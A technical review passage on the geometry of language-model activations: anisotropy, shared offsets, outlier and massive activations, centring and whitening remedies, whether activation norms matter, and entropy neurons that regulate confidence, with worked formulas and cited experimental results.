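In many language models, the activations of two unrelated tokens have a cosine similarity far above zero, sometimes above 0.9. Researchers call this anisotropy, meaning that the activations point in similar directions instead of spreading evenly. It can arise because all the activations share a large offset from the origin, and also because they vary far more in some directions than in others. Subtracting the mean removes the shared offset but leaves the uneven variation unchanged.

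### How an offset raises every cosine

The previous section's model of a shared direction gave every activation the same norm. To drop that restriction, write each activation as $x_i = m + z_i$, where $m$ is the shared vector and $z_i$ is a varying part that averages zero. The dot product of two unrelated activations then averages $\lVert m \rVert^2$, and the squared norm averages $\lVert m \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert z \rVert^2$. Dividing one by the other gives the offset formula:

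$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(x_i, x_j)] \approx \frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert z \rVert^2}.$$

If the shared offset has nine times the squared length of the varying part, unrelated activations have an average cosine of about 0.9. This value is approximate because the average of a ratio is not quite the ratio of the averages, but the error is small when the norms are similar.

An offset doesn't always change which activations are neighbours. If every $z_i$ has the same length and is perpendicular to $m$, as in the earlier model, the nine-to-one ratio gives

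$$\cos(x_i, x_j) = 0.9 + 0.1\cos(z_i, z_j).$$

All cosines now lie between 0.8 and 1, even for activations whose varying parts are exactly opposite, but their order is unchanged. This may be why centring had so little effect on a score based on nearest neighbours in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026). Random pairs in its 21 models had average cosines between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers it compared, yet centring changed the score by only 0.003 on average.

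Centring can change the order of a vector's nearest neighbours when the varying parts differ in length. Suppose $m$ has length 3 and $x$ has a varying part of length 1. The varying part of $y$ also has length 1, and its cosine with that of $x$ is 0.4. The varying part of $w$ has length 0.2 and is at right angles to that of $x$. Before centring, the cosines with $x$ are 0.940 for $y$ and 0.947 for $w$, so $w$ is nearer, but only because it lies close to the mean. After centring, the cosines are 0.4 for $y$ and 0 for $w$, so $y$ is nearer.

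### Centring the three points

The previous section left $a = (10, 0)$ and $b = (1, 0)$ at the same point on the unit sphere, with $c = (9, 4)$ some distance away. The mean of the three is about (6.67, 1.33). Subtracting it before normalising gives:

| Activation | After centring | On the unit sphere |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (3.33, −1.33) | (0.93, −0.37) |
| $b$ | (−5.67, −1.33) | (−0.97, −0.23) |
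| $c$ | (2.33, 2.67) | (0.66, 0.75) |

The cosine of $a$ with $c$ is now 0.33 and with $b$ it is −0.82, so the nearest neighbour of $a$ is $c$, as it was before any normalisation. The points $a$ and $b$ lie in the same direction from the origin, at different distances, but on opposite sides of the mean. Centring has turned a difference in norm into a difference in direction, so centred and normalised activations can still contain some information about the original norms.

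The cosine of −0.82 is also partly due to the small sample. Centred vectors add up to zero, so in a sample of $n$ the average dot product between different vectors is $-1/(n-1)$ times their average squared length. That factor is $-1/2$ for three points but negligible for thousands.

The order of centring and normalising also matters. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares the rows of an unembedding matrix by their dot products with the bias of the final LayerNorm. Normalising the rows without centring them left the new dot products almost uncorrelated with the original ones, but centring first kept the correlation strong.

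### From a narrow cone to a few coordinates

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) drew wide attention to anisotropy in language models. Ethayarajh ran sentences through GPT-2, BERT (a Google transformer that reads text in both directions) and ELMo (an older recurrent network), then averaged the cosine between the activations of randomly chosen words. In the 12-layer GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. The input layers, which don't use context, were almost always less anisotropic, so Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is a by-product of putting words in context. People came to picture all the activations as lying in a narrow cone.

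Ethayarajh subtracted the random-pair average from each measurement to allow for these high baselines. After this correction, words in the same sentence were no more similar in GPT-2 than words picked at random.

More recent measurements suggest that an offset accounts for most of these numbers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the activations of each word type and compares the spread of these averages with the norm of their overall mean. In GPT-2 the spread is about 0.8 times that norm in the early and middle layers and 0.3 times at the last layer. The offset formula then gives cosines of $1/(1 + 0.8^2) = 0.61$ and $1/(1 + 0.3^2) = 0.92$, close to what Ethayarajh found. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2 the ratio is 0.6 to 0.7, which corresponds to cosines of 0.67 to 0.74. (Averages vary less than single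 activations do, so the formula somewhat overestimates the cosines between individual tokens.)

A shared vector could be spread over all the coordinates or concentrated in a few. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Each coordinate's contribution to the cosine was averaged over 500,000 pairs of Wikipedia tokens in four transformers of width 768. Three coordinates supplied 97% of the average cosine in the last layer of GPT-2, and one coordinate supplied 99.6% in layer 11 of XLNet. At XLNet's last layer, a single coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. At its mean value, that coordinate adds 32,400 to an activation's squared length, while the other 767 together add only about 460.

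These coordinates also determine which pairs look similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones. When they removed three from GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 23%.

Yet setting the same coordinates to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the model's output distribution, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT. Their values mostly depend on whether a token is a full stop or comes at the start of the input. Uncentred clusters in these layers could therefore reflect punctuation and position more than meaning or the model's prediction.

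### Why outliers line up with single coordinates

Outlier coordinates are surprising. As the previous section noted, rotating the residual stream need not change a model's outputs, so a large feature should point in an arbitrary direction and spread over hundreds of coordinates.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of outlier coordinates in a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates in which some value exceeded 6. Their main test was kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features point in arbitrary directions, the entries of an activation should look normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the activations.

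Elhage, Lasenby and Olah replaced LayerNorm, which treats coordinates unequally, with an RMSNorm that has one gain for the whole vector. The outliers remained. They then trained a model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, but the outliers disappeared from the stream and reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. This makes rounding error an unlikely cause and leaves the training algorithm, Adam, as the most likely one, because it scales the update to each weight separately. The researchers do not claim to have proved this.

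This means that outlier coordinates are probably a side effect of training and not necessary for the model to work. A remedy applied coordinate by coordinate works only because the outliers happen to line up with the axes, so it would miss the outliers in a rotated copy of the same model.

### Massive activations

The previous section described the extreme values that early MLP blocks write at a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call them massive activations, where "activation" means a single number in the vector. They count a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude. In Llama 2 7B, the massive values are in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The two largest average 2,557 and −1,507, compared with a median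 magnitude of about 0.2. None of the coordinates with massive values was an outlier at many tokens, so massive activations are distinct from outlier coordinates, which shift the whole cloud rather than moving a few tokens far away from it.

On the unit sphere, the distant tokens all lie at almost the same point. A token with values of 2,557 and −1,507 in two coordinates has nearly all its squared length there, so after normalisation it lies at about 0.86 and −0.51 on those axes and near zero on all others, whatever word it represents. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the vectors produced by the model's own normalisation at these positions as sparse and nearly constant. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine above 0.99 between first tokens in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, against 0.62 between tokens at other positions. A clustering algorithm will therefore group these tokens into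 a very tight cluster that is unrelated to the text's meaning.

The model still depends on the cluster. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive values in Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better, became infinite, and average accuracy on five question sets fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing the values with their averages did no harm. The model therefore needs the values as a constant, though they carry almost no information about the input. In the layer where they appear and in later layers, attention concentrates on the tokens that contain them.

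Later work found that this need varies between models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more of them, with a special beginning-of-sequence token in front of the text:

| Model | Perplexity on WikiText | Massive values set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
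| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations by the same definition. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models depend on them.

The token position of massive activations varies. According to *House of Cards* (2024), in Mistral-7B they appear at the first full stop, or at the beginning-of-sequence token if the input starts with one. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace their location to a single coordinate, fixed for each model, in the input to one MLP. When its value at a token exceeds a threshold, the MLP writes massive values into that token's stream.

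Massive activations can also make centring add a shared offset instead of removing one. Suppose that one activation in a hundred has 100 times the norm of the others and always points in the same direction, while the rest are spread evenly around the origin. These large activations move the mean away from the origin by the norm of an ordinary activation. Subtracting the mean then gives every ordinary activation an offset as long as itself, so by the offset formula their average cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. Leaving out the extreme tokens prevents this, and so does averaging unit vectors to find the centre's direction, as Rumbelow does.

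### Offset or stretching

A shared offset strongly affects average cosine, so average cosine can't show whether the activations are also stretched along some directions. *IsoScore* (2021) therefore proposed a score for how evenly variance is distributed across dimensions. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) points out that this score doesn't change when the same constant is added to every activation. GPT-2 and BERT scored below 0.18, where 1 is perfectly even, and later layers did not score significantly lower than early ones. The much-cited rise of anisotropy with depth therefore seems to reflect a growing offset rather than more stretching.

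Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, argued that the cone picture misses isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces in models such as BERT, and reported that activations are isotropic once one allows for these. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, ran k-means and subtracted each cluster's own mean. BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, but GPT-2 did not, contrary to what Cai and colleagues had found. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the results differ because of the use of cosine to measure isotropy. This is plausible because subtracting a cluster's mean brings its average cosine close to zero almost by construction, however stretched the cluster is.

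Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that a set of points can't be isotropic and also contain well-defined clusters. Points in a good cluster are close together, but IsoScore, which measures isotropy, is higher when all points are far apart. When they adjusted word and sentence vectors to suit four classification tasks, clustering improved as IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98.

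Their general claim is too strong, because tight clusters at both ends of every axis would have the same variance in every direction. But $k$ tight clusters spread over at most $k - 1$ dimensions, so the conflict does arise whenever there are far fewer clusters than dimensions, as in their experiments. Some stretching may therefore be the structure that a cluster analysis is meant to find. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) similarly argues that anisotropy may partly reflect how models encode syntax.

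### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

An early explanation for the shared offset was the effect of training on rare tokens. At each training step, the loss pushes the unembedding row of every token that did not come next away from the current activation. Rare tokens are almost never the next token, so their rows drift in a common direction. Many models use the same matrix for input embeddings and unembedding, so the input embeddings of these tokens drift too.

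*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this on models that read characters or bytes and so have few or no rare tokens. These models were anisotropic too, some more so than models that use word pieces. In speech transformers, random pairs of activations had an average cosine of at least 0.2 at every layer. Even an untrained transformer block produced outputs slightly more similar to one another than its inputs were.

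One proposed explanation is that attention itself favours an offset. Attention compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from others, and it needs large dot products to pick out a few tokens. Across training checkpoints of BERT-style models, the average query and average key drifted along the same line, in the same or opposite directions, while attention became more selective. Two image transformers were exceptions to the offset pattern. MiT was isotropic, and ViT had low cosine similarity between activations at every layer.

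Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found a counterexample in Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters have nearly isotropic outputs. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the average cosine after the final LayerNorm was 0.14. That LayerNorm adds the same bias vector $b$ to every activation, but in the larger Pythia models the bias is small relative to the gain, so it creates little offset.

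Machina and Mercer suspect that separate embedding and unembedding matrices help make a model isotropic, but this can't be the whole cause, because GPT-NeoX-20B also has separate matrices and a similar design, yet is clearly less isotropic.

The two findings conflict less than the papers' titles do, because in the 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models the average cosine was high in the middle layers and dropped sharply only at the end. Anisotropy is therefore not inevitable at a transformer's output, but even the best counterexamples are anisotropic in the middle layers, where researchers usually look for clusters.

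### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | Operation | Removes an offset | Evens out the variance | Depends on the axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | subtract the mean | yes | no | no |
| Standardising | centre, then divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | yes | only along the axes | yes |
| Dropping outlier coordinates | delete a few coordinates | only the part in them | partly | yes |
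| Whitening | centre, then rescale along the directions of greatest and least variation | yes | completely | no |
| Excluding position 0 | leave out each first token | no | no, but removes many extreme points | no |

Centring subtracts the sample mean, which removes whatever the activations have in common. If every prompt is a medical question in the same chat format, the mean contains both the medical topic and the format. Removing them is harmless, even helpful, for comparisons within the sample. But a plain-text prompt centred with the same mean will differ from all the others by the missing format, and this difference may determine its cluster. Centring two datasets separately, by contrast, removes the average difference between them. For example, centring harmful and benign prompts separately would remove much of the difference under study.

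The effect of centring also depends on the mix of texts in the sample. Suppose that activations from two kinds of text, A and B, have means $u$ and $-u$, where $u$ is a unit vector, and that each activation also has a random part of length one. In a balanced sample, the overall mean is zero and the average cosine within each kind is 0.5. If 90% of the sample is A, the overall mean is $0.8u$. Centring then moves the mean of A to $0.2u$ and the mean of B to $-1.8u$, so the average cosine falls to 0.04 within A and rises to 0.76 within B. B now looks like a tight cluster and A like scattered noise, although only the mix of the sample has changed.

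An analyst may also want to remove the effect of position. Song and Zhong also computed an average for each position, and these position means trace a smooth curve. On web text, the size of the position means relative to the centred activations was 0.84 in GPT-2 but 0.14 in Llama 2. Subtracting the overall mean from GPT-2 activations therefore leaves a strong effect of position. Subtracting a separate mean for each position removes this effect, but it also removes any differences in content between the openings and later parts of texts.

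Excluding position 0 loses no information if the model always starts with the same special token, because that token can't attend to anything later and so its activation is identical for every prompt. Without such a token, position 0 holds a real word, though massive values usually dominate its activation. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) fed the vocabulary of LLaMA-7B to the model one token at a time. The vast majority of tokens developed very large norms when placed first, so they exclude position 0 from many of their plots. Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B can also have massive values at a full stop, so excluding position 0 isn't always enough. A rule that excludes activations with extreme values removes these too.

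Timkey and van Schijndel compared corrections by how well the resulting cosines agreed with human ratings of word similarity, and standardising worked best. Centring alone also helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates vary so much that they still dominate the cosine. With standardising, later layers agreed with the ratings about as well as middle ones, so the apparent loss of word meaning in late layers came from the uncorrected measure. However, choosing a correction because it brings cosines closer to human judgements of meaning favours the shared-meaning reading, so clusters that match meaning after that correction are weaker evidence for this reading than they seem.

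Standardising also requires data without extreme outliers. If one token in a hundred has a value of 2,557 in some coordinate and the rest are near zero, the standard deviation is about 254. Dividing by it shrinks the differences among ordinary tokens in that coordinate to almost nothing.

Dropping outlier coordinates, or the directions of greatest variance, is safe only if they contain nothing of interest. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that the dominant directions among verbs encode tense. Removing these directions made the activations better for tasks about word meaning, but predicting the next word requires information about tense, so removing them could also hide a cluster based on prediction.

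Whitening is the most thorough of these remedies, but it can erase real clusters. Suppose two clusters in 100 dimensions are centred at 5 and −5 on the first axis, with random variation of standard deviation 1 along every axis. The average cosine within a cluster is $25/(25 + 100) = 0.2$, twice the standard deviation of cosines between random directions in 100 dimensions. The gap between the clusters raises the variance of the first axis to 26, so whitening divides that axis by $\sqrt{26}$ and leaves the others unchanged. The average cosine within a cluster then falls to about 0.01, far too small to show whether two points share a cluster.

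## Does the length of an activation matter to the model?

Centring and whitening change the directions of activations. Normalising them to the unit sphere then discards their norms, which is harmless only if the model makes little use of those norms. The norm at the last layer doesn't affect the next-token distribution, so norms could matter only at earlier layers, where they can affect the output only indirectly.

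### The case that direction is enough

Each attention or MLP part of a pre-norm model normalises its input, so an activation's norm can matter only when the model adds the part's output to the residual stream. Varying norms evidently aren't necessary even there, because language models trained without them do very well.

Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, trained models of this kind at the chipmaker Nvidia. After each attention or MLP part, nGPT rescales the stream itself to length one:

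$$h \leftarrow \frac{h + \eta \odot (\hat{a} - h)}{\lVert h + \eta \odot (\hat{a} - h) \rVert}.$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the part's output, also rescaled to length one, and $\eta$ is a list of learned step sizes, one per coordinate. The stream moves some of the way towards the part's output and then returns to the sphere. In the trained models, the average step was 20 to 25% of the way for attention and 32 to 37% for the MLP. nGPT also rescales the vectors that make up its weight matrices to length one after every training step.

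nGPT models with up to a billion parameters needed about a quarter of the training tokens of an ordinary transformer to reach the same loss on sequences of 1,000 tokens, and about a twentieth on sequences of 8,000, though each training step took 60 to 80% longer on the longer sequences. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, scaled the design up to 30 billion parameters, and it needed about half as many tokens as the baseline. They also changed the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule, so the sphere may not account for the whole gain.

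nGPT does need learned replacements for some of the work that lengths do elsewhere. The dot product of two unit vectors lies between −1 and 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and scores in that range, the softmax could never give any token a probability above about 0.015%. nGPT therefore multiplies each token's score by a learned factor. These factors and the step sizes are the same for every input, whereas the norm in an ordinary model varies from one activation to the next. nGPT's results show that a model can do without this variation, but an ordinary model might still use it.

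Probes offer evidence about ordinary models. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes on seven models and four datasets, covering truthfulness, toxicity and, twice, sentiment. For each combination they used the raw activation, the activation scaled to length one, and the norm alone. Four of the 28 results are:

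| Model | Concept | Raw activation | Direction only | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | sentiment (SST-2) | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | truthfulness | 86.0% | 85.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | toxicity | 80.6% | 80.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | toxicity | 65.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% |

Across all 28, removing the norm never changed the accuracy by more than 0.9 points, and the norm alone did little better than chance. Gemma 2 is the most informative case because its last-token norms vary far more than those of the Llama and Qwen models, so discarding them could have removed more information.

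The four datasets all concern the content or style of a text. A probe for something else, such as the model's confidence, might get more information from the norm. A probe also shows only what information an activation contains, and the model may use the norm in ways that no probe for a concept would detect.

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), rotating one component of the residual stream disrupted next-token predictions and longer continuations far more than shrinking it did. However, shrinking one component also changes the whole vector's direction, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

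### How a longer stream resists updates

Let $h$ be the stream before some attention or MLP part, and let $\delta$ be that part's output. Now multiply the stream by a positive number $\alpha$. The part normalises its input, so its output is still $\delta$. The new stream is

$$\alpha h + \delta = \alpha\left(h + \frac{\delta}{\alpha}\right).$$

The factor outside the brackets doesn't affect the direction. Multiplying the stream by $\alpha$ therefore changes the next direction in the same way as dividing the part's output by $\alpha$. To find the angle $\varphi$ by which the stream turns, split $\delta$ into a component of length $\delta_\perp$ at right angles to $h$ and a component $\delta_\parallel$ along it:

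$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\delta_\perp}{\alpha\lVert h\rVert + \delta_\parallel}.$$

(This holds as long as the denominator is positive.) For example, with $h = (4, 0)$ and $\delta = (0, 3)$:

| $\alpha$ | New stream | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2, 3) | 56° |
| 1 | (4, 3) | 37° |
| 2 | (8, 3) | 21° |
| 10 | (40, 3) | 4° |

The next part therefore computes the same output for every $\alpha$, but the part after that receives a direction that depends on $\alpha$, so the norm changes what that part computes.

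The norm in effect sets how much the earlier layers' writing counts relative to what later layers add. If $\alpha$ is very large, the later layers can barely change the stream's direction, and the model's prediction is roughly what it would get by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding immediately. If $\alpha$ is close to zero, the next part still receives the right direction, but its output then far outweighs everything the earlier layers wrote.

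For many datasets, the effect of length is small. If a part of the model turns a stream of average length by 20 degrees, it turns one that is 8% longer by 18.6 degrees. The effect is large for tokens with massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that in Qwen3-4B, the activation of such a token keeps nearly the same direction through the middle layers, as the formula predicts for a very long stream.

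*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* points out that the norm also matters in training. The same small change rotates a long residual stream vector less than a short one, so doubling the vector's length halves the gradient that reaches it through the next normalisation.

### Steering with a longer activation

Researchers sometimes steer a model by changing its activations as it runs, for example to make its output more positive. Aparin and Gaintseva used steering to separate the effects of angle and norm. Three-quarters of the way through the layers, they turned every token's activation until it had a chosen cosine with a concept's direction, then multiplied its norm by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. The table gives the resulting perplexity on ordinary text as a multiple of the unsteered model's:

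| Cosine with the concept | Norm × 0.9 | Norm × 1.0 | Norm × 1.1 | Norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

Changing the norm at a given cosine changed the steering's success by less than 2.5 percentage points, so the angle largely determined how strongly the concept came through. The norm affected how well the model still predicted text, but it made a large difference only when steering had already made the model unusable, with a perplexity 84 times the normal one instead of 152 times. At a cosine of 0.3, where the model still works tolerably, lengthening the activation by 20% hardly helped.

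Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information other than the concept. This is hard to reconcile with the architecture, because the next layer normalises the activation and so gets the same vector whatever the original length. A simpler explanation follows from the derivation above. Strong steering gives the later layers an unusual input, so their outputs are likely to be wrong, and a longer activation dilutes those outputs when they are added to it. If so, the benefit of length should shrink as steering moves closer to the last layer, and vanish after it. Aparin and Gaintseva steered at only one depth per model, so their experiments can't test this.

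The same reasoning matters for the common method of steering by adding a multiple of the concept's direction, which lengthens the activation as well as turning it. If the activation starts at right angles to the concept, reaching a cosine of $\gamma$ multiplies its norm by $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, which is 1.05 for a cosine of 0.3 and 1.40 for 0.7. When Aparin and Gaintseva chose the amount added separately for each token, so that every token reached the same cosine, adding the direction did much less damage at high strengths than a rotation that kept the norm fixed. But when they added the same amount to every token, restoring the original norms afterwards made little difference, so the norm is not always important, even when the steering is strong.

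### Perturbations of equal size

To compare direction and norm fairly, Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, moved each activation by the same Euclidean distance in two ways. They either scaled it up or down, or rotated it in a random direction without changing its norm. They did this to every token at each of layers 8 to 15 in the 24-layer Pythia-410M, where activations have norms of about 15 to 25. For a norm of 20, a displacement of 1 is a 5% change in length or a rotation of 2.9 degrees, and a displacement of 5 is a 25% change or a rotation of 14.4 degrees.

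On 281 Wikipedia sentences, rotating an activation by a displacement of 1 raised the loss by 0.368, while changing its length by the same displacement raised it by 0.009, a 42.9-fold difference. The result was the opposite on a test of subject–verb agreement, which used 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". Without any perturbation, the model passed on 89.5% of the pairs, meaning it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

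| Displacement | Loss increase, length changed | Loss increase, rotated | Drop in agreement accuracy, length changed | Drop in agreement accuracy, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 20.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 33.5 points | 12.4 points |
| 15 | 4.60 | 7.72 | 36.0 points | 22.1 points |

Most of the difference in loss is expected from the architecture. A small change of length has no effect on the next layer, while a rotation changes that layer's input immediately. The ratio falls at larger displacements partly because the damage from rotation levels off. A rotation of size 10 raises the loss from 4.1 to about 11.2, which is worse than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens.

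The result on agreement is harder to explain. A rotation can raise the loss a lot without affecting agreement if it lowers the probability of both sentences equally, because the same sentence remains more probable. This doesn't explain why changing the lengths harmed agreement so much. Vardhan and Sai Teja propose that the norm encodes how deep a word lies in the sentence's grammatical tree. The correlation between the two is only 0.142, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in norm. Changing the lengths reduced the correlation to 0.036, but randomly changing norms would weaken any correlation with them, whether or not the model uses it.

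Their repair experiments fit the derivation better. They ran the model with perturbed activations but replaced the LayerNorm outputs in layers 8 to 15 with those from an undisturbed run. This undid 29.9% of the damage from changes of length and 13.7% from rotations. A change of length alone can't alter a LayerNorm output, so the repaired part of the length damage must have arisen after an update turned the stream by the wrong angle. Most of the damage remained in both cases, so changes in these LayerNorm outputs explain only part of the effect.

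### How far the perturbation results extend

Random rotations are an imperfect stand-in for real differences in direction, because activations of different inputs differ along structured directions, such as those separating topics, and a model may be more sensitive to these. Aparin and Gaintseva found signs of this when they perturbed steered activations by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) while keeping the norm and the concept's cosine fixed. Perturbations in random directions multiplied perplexity by 1.15 to 1.21, while those along the directions of greatest variance multiplied it by 1.32 to 1.43. This suggests that tests with random rotations underestimate how much direction matters for loss. They may also underestimate how much it matters for agreement, since a rotation along directions that encode grammatical number could disrupt agreement far more.

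The two kinds of perturbation also grow by different amounts as they pass through the model. When each displacement had a size of 5, the error at the last layer was 123.8 for rotations and 38.9 for changes of length, a ratio of 3.18. The sizes therefore match only where the perturbation enters. This growth need not be a flaw if the experiment is meant to measure how much the model depends on direction, because it is part of that dependence. However, later layers aren't necessarily more sensitive to an angular error of a given size, since they receive larger errors after a rotation.

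The growth figures also include the effect of repeated injections. Eight independent displacements of size 5 would add up to about $5\sqrt{8} = 14$ even if the layers left them unchanged. By layer 15, the error from changes of length was 12.7, so the layers hardly amplified it. The error from rotations was 35.9, well above 14.

Pythia-410M is very small by current standards. In Pythia-1.4B, the ratio of the two loss increases at a displacement of 2 was 56.8, compared with 23.2 in Pythia-410M. Vardhan and Sai Teja suggest that direction may matter more in larger models. But the ratio is higher when the displacement is small relative to the length of the activations, so the comparison depends on the norms in both models.

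The pattern doesn't hold in every architecture, which is the most serious limit on the result. In OPT-1.3B, which uses LayerNorm like Pythia, rotations again did more damage to the loss than changes of length, by a factor of 32.7 at a displacement of 2. In TinyLlama-1.1B, the only model tested with RMSNorm, changes of length did about five times as much damage as rotations. Most current models use RMSNorm, so the results from Pythia may not apply to them.

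Vardhan and Sai Teja think the type of normalisation is the likely cause. However, RMSNorm ignores the length of its input just as LayerNorm does, so this can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is that TinyLlama's activations are short. If an activation has a norm of 2.1, shortening it by 2 leaves only 5% of its length, and the next update then far outweighs everything written so far. A rotation over the same distance turns the activation by about 57 degrees, which is severe but preserves the balance between old and new information. Repeating the experiment with displacements set as a fraction of each activation's norm would test this explanation.

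The same paper's probes also give mixed results. In its main comparison, a probe for parts of speech scored 82.3% on full activations and 81.6% on directions alone. In a layer-by-layer comparison in the appendix, the averages were 91.6% and 79.9%. Discarding the norm therefore lowers the score by either 0.7 points or almost 12, and the larger drop would be an exception to the results of Aparin and Gaintseva.

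### Entropy neurons: length as a control on confidence

The clearest case of a model using length is in its last layer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons", which other researchers had noticed in GPT-2. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the middle of an MLP, and it adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. Entropy neurons add unusually long vectors but have almost no direct effect on the scores of individual tokens.

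They can do this because the unembedding matrix nearly ignores some directions. In GPT-2 Small, about 12 of the 768 dimensions have almost no effect on any token's score, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into these. Split the final activation into a part $u$ that affects the scores and a part $n$ that lies in the ignored directions, at right angles to $u$. Leaving aside the gain and any bias, the scores are

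$$\sqrt{d}\;W_U\,\frac{u + n}{\lVert u + n\rVert} \;\approx\; \sqrt{d}\;\frac{W_U\,u}{\sqrt{\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert n\rVert^2}} .$$

A longer $n$ shrinks all the scores by the same factor. The tokens keep their order, but their probabilities become more equal, so the model is less confident. For example, if $n$ is three-quarters as long as $u$, every score shrinks to 0.8 times its value without $n$. If there were only two tokens, with scores 5 apart, the gap would shrink to 4 and the less likely token's probability would rise from 0.7% to 1.8%.

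Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by fixing a neuron's value at its average and measuring how much the loss changed on 25,600 tokens of text. They then repeated the test while holding the final normalisation's scale constant. This made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

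Entropy neurons seem to limit the model's overconfidence. GPT-2 Small becomes very confident about the next token when it reads repeated text. Preventing one entropy neuron from rising above its usual value during the repetition reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong.

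Later work supports the mechanism but suggests that it explains only some differences in confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes versions of GPT-2 in which each LayerNorm divides by a fixed number instead of the activation's own standard deviation. After some further training, the loss was only slightly higher than in the original models. In the modified GPT-2 Medium, three entropy neurons had no effect on the loss, as the mechanism predicts. The model also became overconfident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53, though the paper's authors suspect that the neurons are not the only reason. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after post-training such as instruction tuning. The two versions had largely the same entropy neurons, so these neurons can't explain why their confidence differs.

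In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues gave models a false statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then asked them to complete the same sentence. Some of Phi-1.5's answers matched neither the statement nor the model's earlier knowledge. Fixing 12 entropy neurons at their average values switched 2.5% of these answers to the false statement, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. The highest rate of such switches was 6.2%, in Llama-3-8B.

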